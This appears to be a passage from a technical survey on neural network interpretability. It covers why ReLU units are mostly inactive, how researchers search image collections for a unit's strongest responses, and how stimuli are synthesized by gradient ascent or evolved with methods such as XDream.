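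These experiments show that a network can become sparse even when the images contain no objects, edges or textures and the labels mean nothing. But the later layers were denser without this structure, so natural images and meaningful labels may well account for part of the sparsity in those layers, which contain the units people most want to name.

The experiments also provide little evidence about which inputs activate a unit after ordinary training. Suppose two units are each active at 6% of patches, one for dogs' ears and the other for an arbitrary combination of pixel values. The same training process could have set both frequencies. The images that activate the first unit most strongly would still show dogs' ears, and how often it was active on a new set of pictures would still depend on how many dogs they contained. So the rarity of a feature can explain why a trained unit is off for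 a particular picture, even if it doesn't explain why the network as a whole is sparse.

### A threshold in the tail

In a ReLU network, the immediate cause of sparsity is that most pre-activations are negative. If a unit's pre-activations follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its activation frequency is

p = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the same function as in GELU. A mean of zero gives 50%. A mean 1.28 standard deviations below zero gives 10%, and 1.53 below gives the 6.3% of ViT-B/16. Further out, small changes matter more in relative terms. Moving the mean from 1.28 to 2.28 standard deviations below zero cuts the frequency from 10% to 1.1%.

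A unit can be off for most inputs without a large negative bias, because its weights can also lower its mean pre-activation. If the unit follows a ReLU layer, its inputs are all zero or positive, so many slightly negative weights can together lower the mean substantially. With 1,000 inputs that average 0.5, lowering every weight by 0.002 lowers the mean pre-activation by 1.

Shvetsov and colleagues also moved the threshold directly. In place of the average, they subtracted a chosen percentile of the pre-activations. If Q(q) is the value that q% of the pre-activations fall below, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new value is

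x̂ = (x − Q(q)) / √(σ² + ε)

Applying ReLU afterwards makes about q% of the activations zero, whatever the units detect. The position of the threshold is therefore enough to set the sparsity of a layer.

Real pre-activations needn't follow a bell curve. A unit that responds to a clear feature may have a large cluster of values below zero and a long, thin tail above it. The bell-curve formula would give the wrong frequency for such a unit, and its negative mean would reflect the feature's rarity rather than be a separate explanation for its inactivity. Images of random pixels are a simpler case, because a weighted sum of hundreds of independent pixels is close to a bell curve, with no gap between "present" and "absent". At least in the earliest layers, then, activity on these images is rare only if training has put the threshold in the tail.

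### How training lowers positive activations

Li and colleagues propose that the first steps of training lower positive activations on average, whatever the data. Their argument concerns the last hidden layer at the start of training.

Let p_i be the pre-activation of unit i, and let v_i be the list of its outgoing weights, one for each output of the network. The output is the sum of all the units' contributions:

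f = Σ_i max(0, p_i) · v_i

Suppose the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is half the squared distance between this output and the target y. For a unit j that is active on the current input, the gradient (the rate at which the loss rises with p_j) is

∂loss/∂p_j = (f − y) · v_j

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Writing out f splits this into three terms:

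∂loss/∂p_j = Σ_{i≠j} max(0, p_i) (v_i · v_j) + p_j (v_j · v_j) − y · v_j

The first term averages zero over the random starting weights, because the weights of different units are independent and average zero. The third term also averages zero, because the target doesn't depend on the starting weights. The middle term has a positive average, because p_j is positive and v_j · v_j is a sum of squares. The average gradient is therefore positive, so training, which moves against the gradient, lowers p_j.

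A network with one output and one active unit shows why. Let the unit's activation p be 2, let the target be 1, and let the outgoing weight be 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. If the weight is 0.5, the output is 1, which matches the target, so the gradient of the loss with respect to p is 0. If the weight is −0.5, the output is −1, the error is −2, and the gradient is (−2) × (−0.5) = 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so lowering the activation reduces the loss on average. This happens because an active unit mostly adds noise to the output before the network has learned anything.

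Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct category. The asymmetry is similar. For example, with two categories, an active unit might contribute 1 to the first score and −1 to the second, through weights of 0.5 and −0.5. If no other unit is active, the network gives the first category a probability of 88%. If the first category is correct, the gradient is −0.12, a weak push to raise the activation. If the second is correct, the gradient is +0.88, a much stronger push to lower it. With random weights, the two cases are equally likely, so on average training pushes the activation down.

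The proof covers only the start of training. After the first updates, the outgoing weights depend on the targets and the averages no longer cancel. Training can then strongly push up the activations of units that help, which is presumably how they come to detect anything. In T5, the number of active units kept falling for a while after the start and then levelled off, but this was observed, not proved.

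Pre-activations end up well below zero partly because a ReLU unit uses the same weights for every input. When the unit is off, no gradient passes back through it, so only inputs where it is on change those weights. The gradient for an incoming weight is the gradient for the pre-activation multiplied by the activation arriving along that weight. After a ReLU layer, that activation is zero or positive, so the average effect is to lower the weights. This lowers the pre-activation on other inputs too, including those where the unit was already off.

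Shvetsov and colleagues extend the argument to earlier layers. For a fixed input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it, so the later layers together act like a single set of outgoing weights. These combined weights still average zero at the start of training. The terms that involve two different units no longer cancel exactly, but they average zero or more, so they can only add to the downward push. The proof assumes ReLU and random weights, and it is only approximate for cross-entropy.

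Their experiments support much of this. In a five-layer network trained on random numbers, the average weight became negative in every layer except the first, whose inputs haven't passed through an activation function. Most of the drift happened in the first training steps, when the loss was largest. It also happened with GELU and SiLU, but was weaker. In Li and colleagues' tests on BERT, another language model, pre-activations also shifted downwards with ReLU and GELU, but a network with the activation function tanh did not become sparse. The argument about positive inputs doesn't apply to tanh, because its outputs are symmetric around zero.

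The evidence on batch normalization is mixed. Shvetsov and colleagues say that it disrupts the drift by re-centring the pre-activations, and the ResNet was their one exception. Li and colleagues removed batch normalization from ResNet-18 and found little change in sparsity outside a few layers. They had to change the training to make that network learn at all, which might have masked an effect, but they also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 at the same low learning rate for comparison. Early drift is a well-supported cause of sparsity in networks without such re-centring, but its contribution in ResNets is unclear.

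*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* favours a different account of training. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights at which small changes hardly affect the loss. If a unit's activation is zero, its outgoing weights have no effect on the output for that input, so zeros make the network less sensitive to changes in those weights. The paper suggests that noisy gradients push networks towards flat minima, and that deeper networks may be sparser because this push is stronger in them. Unlike drift, this effect could operate throughout training. The two explanations are compatible, and these experiments don't measure how much each effect contributes.

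### Limited width

Another argument is that if a layer has fewer units than there are useful features, some units, called polysemantic units, have to represent more than one. Two features on the same unit cause confusion mainly when both are present. If the features occur independently, they appear together in a quarter of images when each is in half of them, but in only one image in 10,000 when each is in 1%. Training in a narrow network should therefore favour combinations of features that rarely occur together.

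This could explain why rare features end up sharing units, but it is a weak explanation of why units are off, because each additional feature makes a unit fire more often. A unit that responds to ten independent features, each present in 1% of images, is active on 9.6% of images, almost ten times as often as a unit that responds to only one.

Wider layers should then have a lower activation frequency, because each unit carries fewer features. Li and colleagues found this pattern in T5 and ResNet-18, but they didn't examine what the units detected, so the pattern could have another explanation. In their experiments on two-layer networks, the effect of width also depended on the data. When they trained these networks on random images with fixed random labels, the share of active units was low in narrow networks, rose as the networks became wide enough to fit the data, and fell again in still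 wider ones. When they used real handwritten digits, which even the narrowest network could fit, the share fell as width increased.

### Dead units

The last possibility is that a unit becomes inactive and outputs zero for all inputs, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls the dying ReLU problem. A unit that is off for every training image receives no gradient, so it can recover only if changes in earlier layers happen to activate it.

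In principle, a few units that are always on and many that are always off could produce the same average as a layer of selective units. Li and colleagues checked for this in the first layer of T5 by recording every unit on 409,600 pieces of text. About 93.5% of the units were active less than 10% of the time, and a few were active about half the time. No unit was dead, but the least active one fired on only about 0.001% of the inputs, or roughly four times in the whole test. On a sample a hundred times smaller, it would have had a 96% chance of appearing dead.

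That finding comes from a language model and may not carry over to image classifiers. The APoZ counts don't show how many units in VGG-16 are dead, because the count of 631 doesn't separate units with an APoZ of 91%, which are active at 9% of positions, from any at 100%. But dead units can't be the main reason for the zeros in the network's last convolutional layer unless the few remaining channels are active nearly everywhere.

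A unit's weights and bias are sometimes enough to prove that it is dead, meaning that no image can activate it. In a first layer with pixel values between 0 and 1, the highest possible pre-activation is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights. If that total is negative, the unit is dead. In a later layer, where all inputs are zero or positive, a unit with only negative weights and a negative bias is also dead. For any other unit, inactivity on a probe set is only evidence that it is dead, and that evidence becomes stronger as the set grows.

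### Are mostly-zero units redundant?

Hu and colleagues took a high APoZ as a sign that a unit is redundant. They argued that a unit that usually outputs zero contributes very little to later layers or the final result. They removed the units whose APoZ was more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer, retrained the network, and repeated the process.

The first round of pruning on VGG-16 removed 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer and 619 of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct category is among the five highest scores, fell from 88.44% to 85.90%, then rose to 90.28% after retraining. After six rounds, the network had fewer than half of its original weights and a top-5 accuracy of 89.79%.

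However, the original network in this comparison was not trained further, so some or all of the gain over 88.44% could come from the retraining rather than the removal. Retraining also lets the remaining units compensate for the removed ones, so the final accuracy shows that a smaller network can do the task, but not that the removed units did nothing.

Accuracy before retraining is more informative about how much the trained network depended on the removed units, and it varied a lot. When Hu and colleagues removed high-APoZ units from the last two groups of convolutional layers and both hidden fully connected layers at once, top-5 accuracy fell from 88.44% to 46.65%, so the trained network depended heavily on those units. Retraining raised accuracy to 89.58%.

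The opposing view is that a mostly-zero unit is selective, contributing little on average but a lot on the images that activate it. Li and colleagues reject the idea that sparsity makes units removable, because different inputs activate different units and together may use all of them. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a role. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 categories, so removing a unit that is essential for one category and irrelevant to the rest would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points (50 of 50,000 images).

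Setting the weakest activations to zero separately for each input leaves every unit available for the inputs that drive it strongly. Li and colleagues trained a ViT that keeps only the 128 largest of its 3,072 activations for each patch. Its accuracy on the 1,000-category version of ImageNet was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% for the ordinary ViT, and it performed better on noisy images. Using a strong penalty on activations instead reduced the average share of active units to 1.6% and accuracy to 73.21%.

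Other networks tolerate less sparsity than Li and colleagues' ViT, which works normally with 94% zeros. Shvetsov and colleagues forced different levels of sparsity on four architectures and found that performance was almost flat up to about 70% zeros and then dropped sharply. The curve they fitted to all 79 results falls to about 75% of the best score at 94% zeros. The ViT shows that 70% isn't a general limit, and its number of units may be part of the reason, since 6% of 3,072 units is still almost 200.

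To test whether mostly-zero units are redundant or selective, one would remove equal numbers of mostly-zero, randomly chosen and frequently active units, without retraining, and count the errors in each image category. Hu and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but they did retrain a trimmed LeNet from scratch. In the original network, 33 of the 500 units in the first fully connected layer had an APoZ above 90%. In the retrained network, that layer had only 420 units, but 40 of them were above 90%. If these units existed only because the layer was too large, the smaller layer should have had fewer of them.

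## Searching image collections for a unit's strongest responses, 2009 to 2020

A researcher can find out what activates a unit without knowing why it is usually inactive. The obvious way is to run a large collection of images through the network, rank them by the unit's activation, and look at the highest-ranked ones. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes this method and its main problems, which are deciding how many images to keep for each unit, working out what they have in common, and telling which part of each image caused the response. Erhan and colleagues preferred to synthesize images, but others kept searching through real ones, and much of their work deals with these problems.

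### One pass for all units

The basic search keeps the k strongest responses of every unit in a layer:

1. Give every unit an empty list with room for k entries.
2. Run the next picture through the network once. For each unit, find the highest activation on its map and note the row and column.
3. If the unit's list has room, add the activation, the picture's number, the row and the column. If the list is full, do so only when the new activation is higher than the lowest one on the list, and drop that one.
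4. After the last picture, sort each list and cut out the part of each picture that belongs to the recorded row and column.

Programs usually store each list as a heap, which keeps its lowest entry at the top, so checking a new activation against that entry takes one comparison. Replacing it takes about log₂ k steps, or four to five for k = 20.

Suppose the collection has 1.28 million pictures, about as many as ImageNet's training set, and the layer has 1,000 channels. With k = 20, the lists have 20,000 entries in total. At 12 bytes per entry, they take 240 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

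Storing one number per picture and channel takes 5.1 gigabytes, which is still manageable. But if each map has 28×28 positions, storing the activations at every position takes about 4 terabytes for a single layer.

A network that processes 1,000 pictures per second takes 21 minutes to process the whole collection. Each pass computes all 1,000 channels of the layer, so finding the strongest responses for every channel takes hardly longer than finding them for one. A separate pass for each channel would take 15 days.

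Updating the lists takes little work. If the pictures come in random order, picture number n has a k/n chance of entering a full list of k pictures. Over N pictures, a list therefore changes about k · (1 + ln(N/k)) times, or 241 times in this example.

If a ReLU unit is active on only one picture in 100,000, about 13 of the 1.28 million pictures activate it. The basic search then fills the other seven of its 20 places with arbitrary pictures that produced a zero, but it is better to leave those places empty.

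### Finding the cause within a picture

The recorded row and column give the approximate location of the receptive field in the picture. If neighbouring positions on the map are S pixels apart in the picture, the field for row i, counting from 0, is centred about (i + ½) · S pixels from the top. The same formula gives the distance from the left for columns. With S = 8, a peak in row 10 and column 14 corresponds to a field centred about 84 pixels down and 116 across. If the field is 80 pixels square, the crop runs from 44 to 124 pixels down and from 76 to 156 across.

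In later layers, cropping an image to the unit's receptive field removes very little. After the last pooling step in an AlexNet-type network, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide, out of an input width of 227. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a crop that shows a bird on a branch, where it isn't clear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

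Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to answer this by running the network backwards, a method known as deconvolution. They took the nine strongest activations of each channel on ImageNet's validation pictures and traced each one back to the pixels. The procedure sets every other activation in the layer to zero and then repeats three operations, layer by layer:

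- Unpooling reverses max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. On the way up, the program records where that value was. On the way down, it puts the value back there and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
- Rectification applies ReLU.
- Filtering applies the layer's own weights, flipped horizontally and vertically, to spread each value over the window it came from.

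Each reconstruction looks like a faint piece of the original picture, with the pixels that contributed most to the response standing out. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine crops seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions all showed the grass in the background.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that deconvolution differs from computing the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels only at the ReLU steps. The gradient calculation sets the signal to zero wherever the unit's input was negative in the forward pass, while deconvolution does so wherever the signal itself is negative in the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that deconvolution did not always work well in networks without max pooling, and proposed setting the signal to zero in both cases.

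Zeiler and Fergus also tested what happens when part of the picture is missing, which none of these calculations does. They slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the channel's total activity, which fell sharply when the square covered the part the reconstruction had highlighted. They illustrate this with three pictures, so it is a useful check on the method but not a measure of how often it works.

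Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used masking as their main method. They compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One had learned to recognize the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which are mostly objects. The other had learned to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, from a collection called Places.

For each of a unit's top pictures, they made about 5,000 copies. Each copy had one 11×11 patch of random pixels, and the patches lay on a grid with a spacing of 3 pixels. The change in activation for each copy gave a map of how much each part of the picture mattered. They shifted these maps so that the unit's peak was always in the centre, then averaged them over the top pictures. The average gives the size of the unit's receptive field in practice:

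| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

By the last of these layers, the measured field covers only about 14% of the theoretical area. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' argument that influence is concentrated near the centre, and it allows much tighter crops. Field sizes also vary between units, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in pool5, so a single crop size for the whole layer would be too tight for some units.

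In the example with 1,000 channels and 20 pictures each, masking would take up to 100 million runs of the network, 78 times as many as the search itself. It can also miss a cause that appears twice in a picture. If either eye of a face is enough to activate a unit, covering one eye barely changes the unit's response.

Removing larger pieces partly avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues did this for the scene network's category scores, which are the activations of its output units. They divided each picture into segments and repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal least reduced the correct category's score, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedroom pictures with hand-drawn object outlines, the bed remained in 87% of the final images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

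### What counts as one result

The choice of pooling affects the crops as well as the ranking. Max pooling, unlike mean pooling, provides a peak to crop around. Zhou and colleagues summed over positions to find which kinds of picture excite a whole layer, which didn't require crops.

The basic search also allows only one result per picture. Without this limit, a photograph of a brick wall could fill the whole list for a unit that detects brickwork, and most of the crops would be almost identical. However, the limit also leaves out the second-best example in each picture, even if it looks quite different from the best.

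In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) treated a unit as an object detector to see what it had learned. They used the unit's activation to rank about 10 million regions from the test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard object detection collection. The regions came from their system for locating objects, which picked out about 2,000 overlapping regions of each picture that might contain an object and stretched each one to the network's input size.

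They then thinned out the ranking with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-ranked region, removes any region of the same picture that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next remaining region. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two 80-pixel squares that are 8 pixels apart in the same row have an IoU of 0.82. On a map with S = 8, a cut-off of 0.3 would require a second such square in the same row to be at least six positions, or 48 pixels, away.

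Using regions also changes which pictures can rank highest. A small dog in the distance fills the whole input once its region is enlarged, while a search over whole pictures might miss it. However, the stretching distorts any region that isn't square. Girshick and colleagues report 13 seconds per picture for finding the regions and running the network on them, so the 4,952 test pictures would take about 18 hours. As with whole pictures, a single pass is enough to record every unit's responses.

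Near-duplicates can fill a list even when they are rare in the collection, because copies of a picture produce nearly the same activation and so rank next to each other. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, avoided most of them by taking only one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos for their training set.

When a collection already exists, one has to look for the copies. Girshick and colleagues did this to check whether their test pictures also appeared in ImageNet. They found 31 matches among the 4,952 pictures by comparing identification numbers from the photo site Flickr. They then compared 32×32 versions by a summary of their layout and found the same 31 and seven more, which differed slightly in compression, resolution or cropping. The same comparison would take little compute on a list of top-activating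 images, since 20 pictures form only 190 pairs. Keeping 100 entries per unit during the search instead of 20 would leave enough to replace the copies.

### Which pictures to search

The search always returns the pictures in the collection that activate the unit most, even if none of them contains the feature the unit detects. Le and colleagues considered their test set of 37,000 pictures large enough to find near-optimal stimuli reliably. Nguyen and colleagues are more doubtful, because the space of possible images is vast and any given collection may lack many informative pictures.

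The test set used by Le and colleagues also shows how the choice of pictures can influence the answer. Their network had learned from unlabelled video frames, and they were looking for a unit that detects faces. About 35% of the test pictures were faces, although a face detector had found faces in less than 3% of patches sampled from the training frames. They picked the unit that best separated faces from other pictures in this set, then displayed the 48 pictures from the same set that activated it most. Those were likely to be faces, given how they had chosen the unit. The list illustrates what the unit responds to, but it is not independent evidence. (They also synthesized an image for the unit, which doesn't have this problem.)

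Zhou and colleagues combined 100,000 ImageNet pictures with 108,000 photographs of scenes, ran them all through both the object network and the scene network, and took the 100 pictures with the highest total activation in each layer. In an early layer, pool2, ImageNet supplied 55 of the top 100 for the object network and 47 for the scene network, close to its share of the collection. In the last hidden layer, it supplied 78 for the object network but only 24 for the scene network. Searching the scene network with ImageNet alone would therefore have missed 76 of the 100 pictures that most activated that layer.

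Searching a collection from outside the training distribution can reveal responses that the training images don't, but it can also miss responses the network learned in training. Searching both collections and recording each image's source avoids having to choose between them.

Another remedy is to search more pictures. Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015), in *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, trained a network with 15 billion parameters on 99 million Flickr photographs, without using labels. They then ran 2 million of the photographs through it and displayed the top five for some of the 4,096 units in the last layer. These units responded to buildings, aircraft, text and city skylines, among other things.

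The photographs were a random sample of the collection and had not been chosen for the features the researchers hoped to find, which makes the result more convincing than a list from a set full of faces. But Ni and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they show only a selection of units without reporting how many of the 4,096 had equally clear lists.

Even a large random sample is limited by its source. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which uses a million random pictures from ImageNet's training set to map what a network can represent, warns that the map shows only activations that occur within the sampled distribution. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a program that lets users test images from outside a fixed collection by displaying a network's activations live while they hold objects up to a webcam. Someone who suspects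 that a unit responds to the branch in pictures of perched birds can try a branch without a bird. This is a good way to test a guess, but the user must already have a guess and the right object.

### How many pictures to look at

A single top picture is an unreliable result because another can easily replace it. When Zeiler and Fergus tracked each channel's strongest activation during training, the reconstruction sometimes changed abruptly because a different picture now produced that activation. Looking at the top nine pictures also shows which differences between pictures have little effect on the response. For example, if a channel's top nine pictures show dogs in different poses, its response doesn't depend on one pose.

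Nine may still be too few for a unit that responds to several types of feature. Girshick and colleagues displayed the top 16 regions for some units and the top 24 for others, and one of these units responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They chose not to average the regions, because an average would have blurred the two together. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, and warn that the top nine may show only one of the types of feature such a unit responds to.

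A search for a unit's strongest responses can miss a second preference that is only slightly weaker than the first. Suppose a unit responds to dog faces with activations spread evenly between 0 and 10, and to dot arrays with activations spread evenly between 0 and 8. Suppose also that each appears in 1% of 50,000 pictures, or 500 pictures. About 100 of the dog pictures would have activations above 8, so they would all rank ahead of the first dot array, and no dot array would appear in the top nine or even the top 60 pictures.

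One remedy is to group the pictures by appearance before looking at them. Nguyen and colleagues cluster training pictures and start a synthesized image from the average of each group. A researcher could also display the strongest picture from each group, which would reveal the dot arrays if the clustering separated them from the dogs.

Longer lists take more people to review. Zhou and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label each unit by looking at its top 60 pictures, cropped to the parts that activated the unit. Workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three pictures with strongly negative scores to each set, and workers had to reject them.

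A unit's precision is the share of its strongest pictures that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. For the other 40% or so, the worker could not name a theme that fit more than three quarters of the unit's strongest pictures.

Among the units that passed, more responded to colours and simple elements in early layers, and more responded to objects and scenes in later layers. In pool5 of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings and six detected lamps, each responding most strongly to a different type. But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

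*Places* (2016) applied the same receptive-field method to later networks. It again found that the network trained on ImageNet had more units for object parts, such as dogs' and people's heads, while the one trained on scenes had more units for beds, chairs and buildings.

Precision measures only how well a name fits the images at the top of the list. A lamp unit can have a precision of 95% and still fail to respond to most lamps, as the six specialized units suggest, in which case the name "lamp" would be too broad. Checking for this requires images in which someone has already marked every lamp.

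### A public catalogue

By 2020, the searches were routine enough that their results could be computed once and published. That April, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with a page for every unit in the important layers of eight or nine image classifiers (its announcement gives both numbers), including AlexNet and InceptionV1. The site shows synthesized images, pictures that make a unit respond strongly, and plots of the unit's responses to families of artificial images (InfoQ, 2020). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, the collection contains millions of images.

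OpenAI said that producing such images for a whole network can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, and that looking up a unit now took seconds instead of minutes. A permanent address for every unit also makes claims easier to check. If someone proposes that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from the previous layer, anyone can open the pages for all three units. OpenAI says this kind of browsing led to the discovery of unexpected units, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail borders on a smoother area.

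Readers of a catalogue also can't add new pictures to the search or ask for the 200th result, so a unit whose feature is missing from the probe set will be equally hard for all of them to interpret. Some later catalogues provide more information. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page from a catalogue of InceptionV1, pairs each of a unit's ten strongest pictures with the crop that triggered the unit. *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* lists up to 100 ImageNet pictures for each of 2,560 units in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Each file name includes the picture's rank, activation and ImageNet number, so readers can see how quickly the responses fall off and run the same pictures through another network.

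## Synthesizing a stimulus or steering the search, 2009 to 2023

Ranking the images in a collection can only find images that are already there. When a unit's feature is rare or missing from the collection, a researcher can instead construct an image that activates the unit, or use the unit's responses to earlier images to choose which image to try next.

### Following the gradient

Constructing the image is known as activation maximization or feature visualization, and is the method that Erhan and colleagues preferred in 2009. The aim is to find

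x* = argmax a(x)

where x is the list of all pixel values, a(x) is the unit's activation, and argmax means the x for which that activation is highest. No formula gives x* directly, so the usual procedure starts from random pixels and changes them in small steps:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t

The gradient ∂a/∂x_t is the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel value, and the researcher chooses the step size ε by trial and error. Training a network also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights, whereas this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

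With no other constraint, the result usually looks like noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that the classifier CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, labels "bell pepper", but a person can't recognize anything in it. The number of pixel values in the input, 227×227×3 = 154,587 for CaffeNet, helps explain this. Suppose that, near the current image, the activation is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the activation by about 1.5. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction would typically change the activation by only 0.004. A pattern too faint to notice can therefore produce a large response if it matches the weights, and gradient ascent finds such patterns. It also finds them when it starts from a real photograph. Slight changes to a picture of a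 school bus made one network label it "ostrich".

A regularizer R(x) subtracts a penalty for images that look unnatural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1, so the penalty favours uniform areas over fine noise. Other methods blur the image slightly at each step or penalize extreme pixel values. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step also reduces noise, because a noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer activates the unit when the image moves.

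These measures improve local texture more than overall structure. Images for "bell pepper" often contained several scattered pieces of pepper. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin. They add that the method could also be responsible, since adding another patch of skin is easier than assembling a whole pepper pixel by pixel. Starting from an average of real photographs, or keeping most changes near the centre, made the images somewhat more coherent.

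An image generator constrains the search more strongly. This is a second network, G, that turns a short code h into a picture. Nguyen and others trained one to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations in CaffeNet's layer fc6, with an additional training objective that rewarded realism. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels:

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, which makes noise patterns harder to produce. The images have more natural colours and more coherent objects. But the generator G can only produce the kinds of picture it has learned, so part of that realism comes from G rather than from the unit.

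Different random starts often lead to similar images, so if a unit responds to several types of feature, the images may not show them all. One remedy is to add a term that rewards distance from an image already found, but this requires choosing how to measure the distance and how different the images should be. Another is to maximize two output units at once. For example, maximizing "bird" with "apron", and then "bird" with "candles", gives two distinct images of birds.

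An image can also activate the wrong unit. Maximizing the "hartebeest" unit tends to activate "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. To find what is specific to unit i, one can maximize its share of the layer:

s_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

This favours features that distinguish the hartebeest from the impala, but it may leave out features that both units detect.

For output units, s_i is the probability p(y|x) that the classifier gives to category y. Nguyen and colleagues use this to combine the different goals in a single step:

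x_(t+1) = x_t + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ · ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + noise

The first gradient makes the category more probable, and the second makes the image more like real ones. The random noise adds variety.

### When the unit is silent

A ReLU unit that is off has a gradient of zero, which blocks gradient ascent just as it blocks training. A small change to any pixel leaves the activation at zero, so the first step doesn't change the image. For a unit that is active on 1% of inputs, most starting images probably have this problem.

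The simplest solution is to maximize the pre-activation z instead. It usually changes with the image even when the activation doesn't, and it equals the activation once the unit is on, so the goal stays the same. The method can still fail in a later layer, because the gradient passes back through earlier ReLU units and stops at any that are off. If all the units that feed into z are off, the gradient of z is also zero.

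Optimization can also start from an image that already activates the unit, such as the top result of a search through real pictures, but the synthesized image may keep parts of the starting picture that have nothing to do with the response. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) used this method in one experiment, starting from the 20 ImageNet pictures that activated each unit most strongly. For a convolutional channel, one can also maximize the average over its map, since a single active position is enough to provide a gradient.

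Smooth activation functions don't remove the difficulty. The derivative of GELU is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. At z = −2 this is −0.085, so gradient ascent on the output lowers the pre-activation z. The output rises from −0.046 towards zero while the unit moves further from a strong response. This happens whenever z is below about −0.75, which is another reason to maximize z itself.

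### Evolving images without a gradient

A living neuron provides responses but no gradient. XDream is a method for finding a neuron's preferred images from the responses alone, and it works in a loop:

1. Start with 20 random image codes.
2. Use an image generator to turn each code into a picture.
3. Show the 20 pictures and record the response to each.
4. Use a genetic algorithm to propose 20 new codes. An algorithm of this kind favours the codes with the strongest responses, recombines them and adds small random changes.
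5. Return to step 2.

After 500 rounds, the neuron has seen 10,000 images, a feasible number for an experiment with an animal. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on units in image classifiers, without using their weights or gradients. This allowed them to compare the evolved images with all 1,431,167 pictures in their copy of ImageNet. Their main example is the "goldfish" output unit of CaffeNet:

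| Search | Images shown | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet pictures | 10,000 | 30.67 |
| All ImageNet pictures | 1,431,167 | 40.55 |
| XDream | 10,000 | 72.42 |

XDream's activations levelled off after about 300 rounds, or 6,000 images. Brute-force search improves much more slowly, because the highest activation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs. In this example, the highest activation rises by about 4.6 for every tenfold increase in photographs. At that rate, a search would need some 13 trillion photographs to reach an activation of 72.42. This estimate is an extrapolation from two values, and perhaps no photograph could reach that level.

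The goldfish unit is fairly typical. Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the evolved images generally produced stronger responses than the best picture in all of ImageNet. In the other two, the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, they were not significantly better than the best of 10,000 random pictures. An earlier paper, *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (2019), reports that the gain over the best natural image was larger in late layers than in early or output layers, and that evolving pixels directly worked poorly in most layers. The generator is therefore an important part of the method.

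Across ten random starts, the final activation varied by less than 10% (one standard deviation). Starting from a unit's 20 best ImageNet pictures made no clear difference in an early layer, conv2, but led to stronger responses in later layers. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that later units are more selective, so a search of 10,000 images ends further from their optimum. For such units, the activation XDream reaches could be well below the maximum.

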